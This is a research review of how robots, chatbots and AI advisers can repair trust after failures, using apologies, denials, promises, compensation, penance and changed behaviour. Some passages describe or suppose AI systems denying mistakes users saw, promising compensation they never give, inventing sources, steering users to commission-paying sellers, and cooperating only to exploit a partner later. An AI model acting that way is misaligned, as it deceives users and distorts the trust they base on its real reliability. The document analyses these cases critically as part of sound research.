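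*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) suggests that denials work by misinforming people, explanations by informing them and promises by encouraging them to forget. "Misinforming" doesn't quite fit all denials, since some are true. For example, if a robot denies fault by saying that the warehouse swapped the labels, and the warehouse did swap them, the denial is also a correct explanation.

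The four kinds also overlap in other ways. The sample explanation admits fault, but an explanation can also deny responsibility, as in "the warehouse tore the label". An apology can blame the robot itself or its circumstances. The error account that Kox and colleagues tested combined an apology with an explanation. So two researchers testing "an apology" may be testing rather different messages.

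### Competence and integrity between people

The best-known finding about these repairs comes from research on people. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked participants to act as managers hiring an accountant who had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client in a previous job. For some participants, the accusation was that the applicant didn't know the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. For others, it was that the applicant had broken the rules on purpose, a failure of integrity. The applicant then either apologised or denied the accusation. Apologies repaired trust better than denials when the accusation concerned competence, but denials worked better when it concerned integrity.

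The usual explanation is that people weigh good and bad evidence differently for competence than for integrity. Skilled accountants sometimes slip up, so one bad return is weak evidence of incompetence, and an apology suggests that the accountant has learned from it. Good behaviour, however, is weak evidence of integrity. An accountant who cheats on one return in ten will still file ten honest ones in a row about 35% of the time, but a single proven fraud is enough to show dishonesty. An applicant who apologises for a fraud supplies that proof, while a denial leaves room for doubt.

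*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) used similar reasoning to predict that neither confirming nor denying an accusation is a poor response to both integrity and competence violations. Silence doesn't address guilt, which matters most after an integrity violation, or give any sign of improvement, which matters most after a competence violation. Two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, supported the prediction.

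Kim and colleagues found in 2006 that an apology accepting all the blame worked better after a failure of competence, while one that put some of the blame on circumstances worked better after a failure of integrity.

Denial has an advantage only while the accusation is open to doubt. In the 2004 research, once evidence of guilt appeared, people who had apologised regained more trust than people who had denied the accusation. In a prisoner's dilemma, evidence of the defection exists from the start because the partner has seen the agent's move, so the agent can deny only that it meant to defect.

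### Robots that apologise and robots that deny

In *I don't believe you*, Sebo (2019) tested the same combinations with a robot. The 82 participants played a competitive game in which the robot broke a promise. The robot then presented the broken promise as a failure of either competence or integrity, and either apologised or denied responsibility. Participants were significantly more likely to retaliate when the robot denied responsibility for an integrity violation, although research on people suggests that denial is the better response to that kind of violation.

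Denial may have failed because the participants had watched the robot break its promise. In their questionnaire answers, though, the effects of apology and denial depended on whether the failure concerned competence or integrity. So some of the human pattern may carry over to what people report about a robot, even if not to how they treat it.

*Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) also compared the two kinds of violation. Integrity violations damaged moral trust more, while competence violations affected trust in the robot's performance. But denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did after either kind of violation. People with a trusting disposition were more receptive to apologies.

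Denial may still protect trust that a person hasn't yet lost. In the delivery experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, the robot responded to its failures with different messages. The fitted model suggests that people who trusted the robot highly were most likely to keep that high trust if it denied the mistake, presumably because they blamed something else. When the robot gave a long explanation that included how it was fixing the problem, the probability that their trust stayed high was 0.74.

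For people whose trust was already low, a long explanation was most likely to restore it, and denial never did. The experiment was very small, so denial's zero success rate is not a reliable estimate. Mangalindan and colleagues say designers should consider denial only if it doesn't manipulate the truth.

Whether an agent should blame itself when it apologises may depend on how human it seems. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, 193 people made investment choices over five rounds with advice from a human-like or machine-like agent. When its advice failed, the agent apologised and blamed either itself or something external. According to *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), which summarises this research, human-like agents restored more trust when they blamed themselves, and machine-like agents did so when they blamed their circumstances.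 *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes apologies in which the robot blames itself as fairly dependable across different failures, and notes that denial can be worse than no repair at all.

Studies of people have found that apologies work better after failures of competence and denials work better after integrity violations. Some robot experiments have reproduced both results, but the evidence is much less consistent for denials than for apologies.

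Benevolence has received less attention. Esterwood and Robert (2022) noted in a review that research on robots had not explicitly examined violations of benevolence, such as a robot undermining one teammate to serve another. Kox and colleagues have since studied something close to such a violation, using a partner that put speed before safety.

### How much repair adds to silence

Trust can recover without any attempt to repair it, so researchers can measure the effect of an apology, denial, explanation or promise only if a comparison group sees the same failure and hears nothing. In 2025 Esterwood and Robert published a meta-analysis of 22 robot studies that had such a group, with 3,763 participants in all.

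Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that repair had a statistically significant but small effect on trust, and that apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood called the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

By convention, a small effect is about 0.2 standard deviations. On a five-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a repair with an effect that size would add 0.2 points. The explosion in the experiment by Kox and colleagues lowered ratings of the partner's ability by 1.6 to 1.8 points on a five-point scale, so a small repair would make up about an eighth of such a loss. If we picked at random one person who had heard the repair and one who hadn't, the first would trust the robot more about 56% of the time. These numbers illustrate the convention and are not Esterwood and Robert's estimate.

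Small effects also help explain why single experiments on repair contradict each other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need nearly 400 people in each group. The studies in the meta-analysis averaged 171 people across all their groups. Even with just two groups, a study that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.43 standard deviations. Most such studies would miss a real effect of 0.2, and those that found a significant one would usually exaggerate it. If researchers were less likely to publish studies that found no effect, the pooled average may be too high.

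The average may still hide cases where repair works well. If an apology helped a good deal after a sensor fault and a denial backfired after a broken promise, the two results would partly cancel out. Esterwood and Robert found that some strategies work better than others. Their average result is a good reason not to expect much from repair messages in general, but weaker evidence against a message that suits the failure.

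These studies compare repair with silence, which is itself a poor response when one person violates another's trust. If people also hold silence against a robot, the baseline is weak, and the small advantage of repair looks even less impressive.

### Repeated failures

Trust is harder to repair when the machine keeps failing. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that violated their trust three times and tried to repair it. By the third violation, no apology, denial, explanation or promise had fully restored trust.

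Restoring trust fully is a demanding standard, and sometimes the wrong one. Suppose a robot picks ten boxes and gets the third, sixth and ninth wrong. In the Beta model, with the numbers used earlier, trust starts at 0.67 and is 0.47 after the tenth box. A message that restored trust to 0.67 would make someone trust the robot more than its record justifies.

Another objection to testing repair this way, raised in *When Robots Say No* (2025), is that trust may not have time to recover before the next violation. The robot in that paper explains itself during the violation instead of afterwards. Nayyar and Wagner had earlier found that well-timed explanations increase trust.

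Another experiment used the schedule of mistakes described above. Its 400 American participants, recruited online, checked whether a simulated warehouse robot had picked the right boxes, and lost points if they approved a wrong one. After each mistake the robot apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent, depending on the group. In a fifth group it made no mistakes. Before starting, participants rated how capable the robot seemed of conscious experience, such as feeling fear or joy, and of intentional agency, such as planning and self-control.

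Apologies and denials worked better on people who saw the robot as more conscious. Promises showed no clear relationship with perceived consciousness, and perceived agency made no detectable difference to how well any of the repairs worked. Among people who thought the robot had a lot of conscious experience, apologies and denials still worked after several mistakes, so the three-strikes result may not hold for everyone.

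An apology may seem sincere only to someone who thinks the robot can feel regret. But the researchers measured these beliefs rather than assigning them, and their main comparisons were among the three repairs, with no robot that stayed silent. People who see a robot as conscious may forgive it more readily whatever it says. The weaker relationship for promises is some evidence against this, although the difference between denials and promises just missed significance (p = 0.06). A designer could exploit the result by making a robot seem more conscious. Its apologies would then persuade more people, even though it would be no more likely to pick the right box.

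In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) studied sequences of failures by a robot working alongside people. Participants gave higher ratings to robots that showed full or even partial awareness of a failure, particularly a failure in grasping or planning.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's expressions and apologies made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in its reliability and capabilities. Optimistic participants tended to accept a single error and were largely indifferent to the apology, while pessimistic participants cared most about seeing the robot correct the error. After two errors, people were less willing to give the robot more work.

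*A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective repair when a robot repeatedly violated people's trust during a shared task. Compensation increased trust and willingness to work with the robot again, and it reduced discomfort.

### Promises that the machine breaks

Some early robot research found promises more effective than apologies or denials, but people can hold a broken promise against the robot. Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, in *Robot Broken Promise?*, studied a robot whose words repeatedly failed to match its non-verbal signals. It tried to repair trust with apologies, some of which included a promise or warning. Research reviewed in *WSM-Aware HRI* suggests that the promise is the riskier addition, because trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler repairs.

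A broken promise can do this extra damage without making the next failure any more likely. In the earlier example, a first defection raised the probability that the agent always defects, rather than that it made a mistake, to 47%, and a second in a row would raise it to 88%. If both kinds of agent would have made the same promise after the first defection, the promise changes neither figure. But the second defection would then break the promise as well as losing the person points, so the person would have reason to doubt the agent's integrity too.

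A warning that the fault might recur should have the opposite effect, because a person who expects another failure has less trust to lose when it comes. The warning may also make them rely on the machine less in the meantime, which is sensible if the warning is accurate.

A machine can keep a promise to improve only if it is able to improve. GPT-5.2 started every game in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment with no memory of earlier games, so it could not have acted on a promise made in one of them. Esterwood advises that a robot should master a new task before trying to repair trust, because otherwise it risks losing that trust for good.

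### Which apologies people prefer from a chatbot

Chatbots routinely apologise for refusing requests and for getting things wrong. Ashktorab and colleagues asked 162 people which kinds of apology they preferred. Participants read three conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, Alice said she liked problem-solving and teamwork, and the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching. In another, the chatbot cited an article that didn't exist. In the third, it got the time of a reservation wrong.

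Alice pointed out each mistake, and participants chose between two replies with different types of apology. A rote apology was only "I'm sorry". An explanatory one also gave the cause, such as a failure to allow for time zones. An empathic one acknowledged the trouble the mistake might have caused. The same correction followed every apology, and each participant compared every pair of the three apologies for every mistake.

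| Mistake | Order of preference | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three pairs |
| Biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. Of those who rejected one, 12% complained that it made excuses or shifted the blame. This was a particular problem with the career advice, where the chatbot attributed its assumption about women to stereotypes in its training data, and some participants took that as a justification. Rote apologies came last, but some participants favored them, most of them because they were short.

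These preferences don't show that any of the apologies restored trust. Participants were reading about someone else's trouble, the chatbot always corrected its mistake, and Alice always ended up satisfied. Ashktorab and colleagues did ask whether people would trust the chatbot to answer correctly next time, but about each mistake, not each apology. People were more willing to trust it after it gave the wrong time than after it gave biased advice or invented an article.

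The explanation for the invented article was that the chatbot generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. This candid explanation gives the user good reason to expect more invented articles. If trust should match reliability, an explanation like this one should lower trust. About 7% of those who rejected an explanatory apology said that the explanation made the chatbot less credible.

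People who credited chatbots with less agency were more likely to prefer empathic apologies. This seems to conflict with the warehouse experiment, where the robot's apologies worked better on people who saw it as more conscious. But the two experiments measured different beliefs, and someone may like a considerate message without trusting the machine more because of it.

### Repair by chatbots and financial advisers

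*Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025) reports an experiment that measured 357 people's trust after they used a customer-service chatbot in a simulated online shop. The chatbot either misunderstood them or failed to understand them at all. It then tried one of four repairs or, for comparison, made no attempt at repair.

In two of the repairs, the chatbot did what a person might do: it apologised, or it asked the user to help, for example by pointing out where the error was. The other two, local explanations and counterfactual options, came from research on explainable AI. A local explanation shows how much each part of the input contributed to one answer, so a customer might see that the word "jeans" had counted most. Counterfactual options give the user alternatives to choose from.

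After the chatbot made a mistake, the apology, the local explanation and the counterfactual options all led to significantly more trust than no repair. Asking questions did not, perhaps because it left the user to resolve the mistake. Human-like and system-like repairs did not differ significantly overall.

These effects may have been larger than the typical effect in the robot studies. If the 357 people were divided evenly among five groups, each group had about 71, and a simple comparison between two groups of that size needs a difference of about a third of a standard deviation to be significant. But the chatbot made only one error, and people rated their trust soon afterwards, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit would last or whether it would survive another error.

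Konopka and Wiesche also published a journal article based on 261 participants, which TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* summarises. Human-like and system-like repairs again restored reported trust about equally, but people were significantly more likely to keep using the chatbot after a system-like one. This may be because a list of options helps customers finish the task, rather than because they trust the chatbot more.

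Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, studied financial advice, where errors cost money. In their first experiment, with 189 people, participants initially favoured algorithmic advisers over human ones. In the second, the researchers followed 294 people through three rounds, varying the adviser's accuracy and the explanation it gave after an error. Han and Ko report that accuracy builds trust, a single error reduces it substantially, and explanations then help repair it. Three rounds are too few to distinguish a lasting repair from a brief improvement.

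### What a machine's apology is worth

*Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots produce apologies only because they echo what people say, and that they are probably not the kind of agent that can apologise. A serious apology normally involves accepting responsibility and committing to reform. Ashktorab and colleagues answer that, for studying how users react, it is enough that users can easily imagine the output to be an apology.

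People have reason to give a machine's apology little weight. People often find it hard to say sorry, so a person's apology is some evidence that they mean it, but chatbots have no such difficulty. If agents that always defect apologise as readily as those that defected by mistake, an apology doesn't help a person tell them apart. The small average effect of robots' attempts to repair trust may be partly due to people sensibly discounting them.

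A specific explanation can be more useful than a vague apology "for any confusion", because the user may be able to check it. If a tax assistant explains that it applied last year's rates, the user can look up this year's rates, correct the return and test whether the assistant now gets a similar question right.

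## Repair through changed behaviour

A tax assistant that gets the next question right gives its user better evidence than one that only apologises. In the earlier example, the probability that an agent always defects rose to 47% after it defected in the first round. If any agent would apologise, an apology leaves that figure unchanged, but cooperating in round two would reduce it to zero.

Some unreliable agents are harder to detect, because an agent that plans to exploit someone can cooperate for a while first. But an agent can lose points by cooperating, whereas it loses none by apologizing. Suppose a person and an agent are stuck in mutual defection, earning 1 point each a round, and the agent starts cooperating to win the person back. It loses a point in each round in which the person still defects. Once the person cooperates, the agent can defect and gain 4 points (5 instead of 1) before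 the person stops cooperating again, or keep cooperating and gain 2 points (3 instead of 1) in every later round.

Four rounds of unreturned cooperation by the exploiter would cancel out its gain, while the cooperative agent would recover its losses in two. After three or fewer rounds, the exploiter would still keep some of its gain, so a short run of good behaviour is weaker evidence than a long one.

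### Paying a penance

*When Talk Is Not Cheap* (Bottom, Gibson and colleagues, 2002) tested whether people want more than words after a defection. In the study, 225 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a program they believed was another student. After 5 or 15 rounds of cooperation, the program began to defect. A few rounds later, it apologised and suggested they both return to cooperating.

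Some students received only the apology and the suggestion. For others, the program added a penance, in which it would cooperate for one or two rounds while the student defected and took the highest payoff. It asked another group, "What will it take for you to cooperate again?" Many students ignored this question, and the researchers suspected that it seemed to shift responsibility to the victim. They recruited 40 more students and changed the question to "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?"

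The experimenter then announced that five rounds remained. The table shows how often students cooperated in those rounds, when they had less and less to gain from it.

| What the program added to its apology | Cooperative choices out of 5 | Students who never cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 2.2 | 40% |
| One round of penance | 3.5 | 11% |
| Two rounds of penance | 3.3 | 15% |
| "What will it take…?" | 1.9 | 44% |
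| "What can I do…?" | 3.9 | 0% |

Penance made students much more cooperative, but two rounds of it worked no better than one. The students who answered "What can I do" asked for about one and a half rounds on average, which was less than they had lost, since students typically got nothing in about four rounds before the apology.

The program gave up too little to explain why penance worked. Mutual defection earned only 0.03 points, so the program lost almost nothing by doing a round of penance instead of continuing to defect. An exploiter could have done the same and then made 4 points from its next defection. Bottom and colleagues think that students took penance as a sign of commitment, and that its size mattered less than whether it was real. Penance also gave students a chance to see the program do what it had promised.

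Every group received an apology, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the apology had. The students who heard "What can I do" also joined later than the others, which makes their result less certain.

Later research supports the idea that penance works as a sign. In four experiments reported in *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression* (2011), penance and regulation (safeguards against further misconduct) could both repair trust to the extent that people saw them as evidence of repentance.

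A person who thinks that a program has no use for points may see no repentance when it gives some up. The person still receives the points, though, and a safeguard doesn't depend on the machine feeling anything. For example, if a shopping agent has been steering its user towards sellers that pay commission, its developer could block all commissions.

### Good conduct after a lie

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) reports an experiment in which good conduct restored trust without any message, but much less fully after a lie. In each of seven rounds, the 262 participants received $6 apiece, which they could keep or pass to a partner. Passing the money tripled it to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers had scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round.

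The partner also lied to half of the participants, promising before each of the first two rounds to return $12. Before the third round, it either promised to always return $9, apologised, did both or sent no message.

Trust largely recovered among participants who received no messages at all. The researchers' model predicts that about 89% of them would eventually pass the money, compared with 52% of those who had heard the lies and received no later message. These predictions extend beyond the seven rounds, but the gap was already 36 percentage points in round six.

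The promise to return $9 sped up recovery when the partner had not lied. In round three, the share of participants who passed the money was 58 percentage points higher with the promise than without it. By round six the difference was 7 points and no longer significant, because participants without a promise had by then seen the same good conduct. When the partner had lied, the promise raised the share by only about 7 points even in round three. The apology made no significant difference to recovery in either case.

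Schweitzer and colleagues point out that their design favoured the recovery of trust, because participants learned each round what the partner would have returned, even if they had kept the money. Someone who stops using an AI assistant usually gets no such information. A free trial or a record of what the system would have advised could let people see an improvement before they take another risk.

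### Compensation that a robot only announces

Compensation was the most effective repair in *A robot should compensate for its mistakes*. *Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023) appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. In that account, the compensation consisted of words, and the robot's behaviour never improved.

The analysis covers 217 people who searched an online maze for coins with a robot teammate. In each of seven rounds, the person and the robot each decided whether to add their coins to a team score or keep them. The robot contributed in the first three rounds. In the last four it committed either a performance violation, by finding no coins, or a moral violation, by keeping the coins it had found. After each violation it apologised, denied fault, explained itself, offered compensation or stayed silent.

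In one compensation message, the robot said it would add some of its points to the participant's score to make up for its performance. In another, it said it would find extra coins in the next round. But it went on finding nothing or keeping its coins until the game ended. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to work with it again.

| Robot's response | After performance violations | After moral violations |
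|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Silence | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Denial | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Apology | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Explanation | 2.9 | 2.6 |

Overall, people were more willing to work again with a robot that offered compensation than with one that apologised. They also trusted the compensating robot's performance more than they trusted the performance of one that apologised or explained itself. Nagy found no significant advantage of compensation over silence on either measure, so offering compensation may mainly have avoided the harm done by repeated apologies. People who heard the apologies rated the robot less honest than people who heard nothing did, perhaps because it apologised four times without changing.

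Moral violations made people much less willing to work with the robot, lowered their trust in its morals, and led them to share fewer coins. The type of repair message had no significant effect on sharing, but Nagy's test included the rounds before the robot had sent one, so it could easily have missed a difference.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about compensation that a robot actually pays. If a robot announces compensation and people can see that none arrives, it breaks another promise. In the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, a further promise did very little to restore trust after lies.

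### Better accuracy and news of an update

An adviser usually has no points to give up, so the main change it can make is to give better advice. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) tested how far better advice restores trust, with and without an accompanying message. The 300 participants judged whether an AI had correctly identified 30 images. Half of the participants saw shapes and half saw animals.

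Some images were familiar, such as circles and cats. Others showed invented shapes or little-known animals, such as the markhor. Participants received no feedback, so they could check the AI's accuracy only on the familiar images, and they used what they learned there to judge the rest. When the AI had just named a familiar image correctly, the odds that they would accept its next answer about an unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high.

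The AI was right 80% of the time for the first ten images, 20% for the next ten and 80% for the last ten. After each set, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7. When the AI became inaccurate, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. Before the last ten images, most participants read a message in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or said its underlying model had been updated. A comparison group read no message.

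In the comparison group, better accuracy only partly restored trust. The table shows how far trust in the other groups ended above or below trust in that group. The figures are derived from the differences that Pareek and colleagues report and are adjusted for each participant's earlier trust in the AI.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
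| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Telling participants that the AI had been updated left their trust higher than before the AI became inaccurate, although Pareek and colleagues give no significance test for that rise. The update message repaired trust significantly better than silence, a promise or a denial. Denial was the least effective in both tasks, but not significantly worse than silence. Some participants thought the AI was trying to deceive them when it denied mistakes they had seen.

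The update message outperformed silence by about 0.7 standard deviations, far more than the small average effect of verbal repair in robot studies. Each group had only 30 people per task, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the two tasks gave nearly the same result.

The update message may have worked because it gave people a reason to expect better answers. An AI that promises to do better might be unable to, and one participant assumed the AI had already been doing its best. A new model could plausibly give better answers, and it also suggests that the earlier errors came from a fault in the old model. One participant said the update message made them less suspicious that the AI was giving wrong answers on purpose.

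### Ending a cycle of retaliation

In a repeated game, an AI can change its conduct immediately. In the fifty-round example, one early defection led a person playing tit-for-tat and an AI that copied the person's moves to take turns exploiting each other, and each scored 125 points. The AI can stop this by cooperating after the person's first retaliation.

| Round | Person | AI that keeps copying | Person | AI that accepts the punishment |
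|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Each side has now exploited the other once, and both cooperate for the remaining 48 rounds, finishing with 149 points each. Game theorists call this kind of strategy contrite tit-for-tat because it does not retaliate when punished for its own defection.

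If both players are already defecting every round, one of them has to cooperate first, because there is no single punishment to accept. If the AI goes first, it loses a point. A tit-for-tat player will cooperate in the next round, and the AI must cooperate in that round too, or the two will return to alternating defections.

A grim-trigger player would keep defecting whatever the AI did, and this strategy seemed to be common among people who played against GPT-5.2. But people who seem to have stopped cooperating for good can change their minds. Most students did so in the experiment by Bottom and colleagues when the program offered a penance.

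Announcing the cooperative move should help, because otherwise the person might take it for a slip or a trap. The AI could say that it will cooperate in the next two rounds even if the person defects, and then return to copying the person's moves. The person can check the promise to cooperate within two rounds. Bottom and colleagues cite experiments by Lindskold and others in which a combination of conciliatory moves, cooperative messages and measured retaliation worked best. This combination also helped after one side had threatened or insulted the other.

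The offer needs a limit, or the person could exploit it. Generous tit-for-tat, for example, forgives no more than a third of defections with these payoffs.

S#, an algorithm published in 2018, combines such moves with messages. It builds on S++, the learning algorithm that people played against in the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues. S# chooses among a set of strategies and sends messages describing the one it is following. In some strategies, it proposes a way to share the payoffs and warns that it will punish any departure from the proposal. If the partner profits by departing, S# announces a punishment and continues it until the partner has lost the gain. It then sends a message saying the partner is forgiven and returns to its proposal.

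Researchers tested S# and its predecessors in three studies with 220 people. In the last study, participants played three kinds of repeated game without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Without messages, neither kind of pair cooperated often. When players could send short messages from a fixed list before each round, mutual cooperation roughly doubled for both.

The players' actions after sending messages also mattered. S# usually carried out the plans it announced, because its messages came from the strategy it was following. Many people broke their word or abandoned cooperation that had been going well, and this nearly always lowered their own scores. S# protected itself from partners who did this by giving less weight to their later proposals.

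Players could send messages from the first round, and these may have prevented many breakdowns, so the doubling doesn't measure repair alone. The result might be weaker if people knew they were playing a machine. But it shows that a fairly simple algorithm can use threats and forgiveness in a way people understand.

### Whether the restored trust is warranted

In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, the AI was equally accurate in every group, so the differences between groups in final trust came from the messages alone. The update message raised trust by about 0.7 points compared with silence, roughly as much as trust had fallen when the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20%. Under the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, the fall was warranted because the AI's accuracy caused it, but the extra trust was not, because the message caused it.

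However, if the message was true, it could have been a good reason to trust the AI more. With the numbers used earlier, the Beta model puts trust at 0.59 after the first ten answers, 0.28 after the next ten and only 0.35 after the last ten, because it never discounts old failures. A person who learns that a new AI model has replaced the old one can reasonably start counting again. Eight right answers and two wrong ones would then bring their trust back to 0.59.

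Starting again would not raise trust above its original level, though, because the AI was only as accurate as it had been at first. Trust above that level therefore looks like overtrust, unless people had reason to think the new model was better than the old one at its best. Ratings on a seven-point scale can't show whether people overtrusted the AI, because no particular rating corresponds to an accuracy of 80%.

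The case for repair is that people may otherwise abandon a system that would help them. Someone who can't identify a markhor would do well to accept the answers of an AI that is right 80% of the time. If they ignore it because of a fault that its developer has since fixed, they lose the benefit of the fix. Good performance might eventually bring them back, but only if they keep watching the AI's answers. A true message about the fix could spare them many poor decisions.

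One reason for caution is that a developer can announce an update without fixing anything. Pareek and colleagues didn't test an AI that announced an update but stayed inaccurate, so their experiment can't show how quickly people would notice. People would probably notice soon with images of cats and circles, but they might never notice with unfamiliar images, where they need the AI most.

A user can test a claimed repair by asking questions to which they already know the answers. If they initially think it equally likely that the AI is still right 20% of the time or is now right 80% of the time, each right answer multiplies the odds that it has improved by four, so three in a row would raise them to 64 to 1. The test needs new questions of the kind that went wrong, because a developer might have corrected only the answer that drew the complaint. The results will apply to harder questions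 only if the AI does about as well on those.

Small improvements are much harder to detect. If an update supposedly raised accuracy from 90% to 95%, twenty right answers in a row would be only about three times as likely if the claim were true as if nothing had changed. Few users would ask enough questions to be sure, so most would need the developer to publish what went wrong, which version fixed it, and how the old and new versions did on the same large set of questions.
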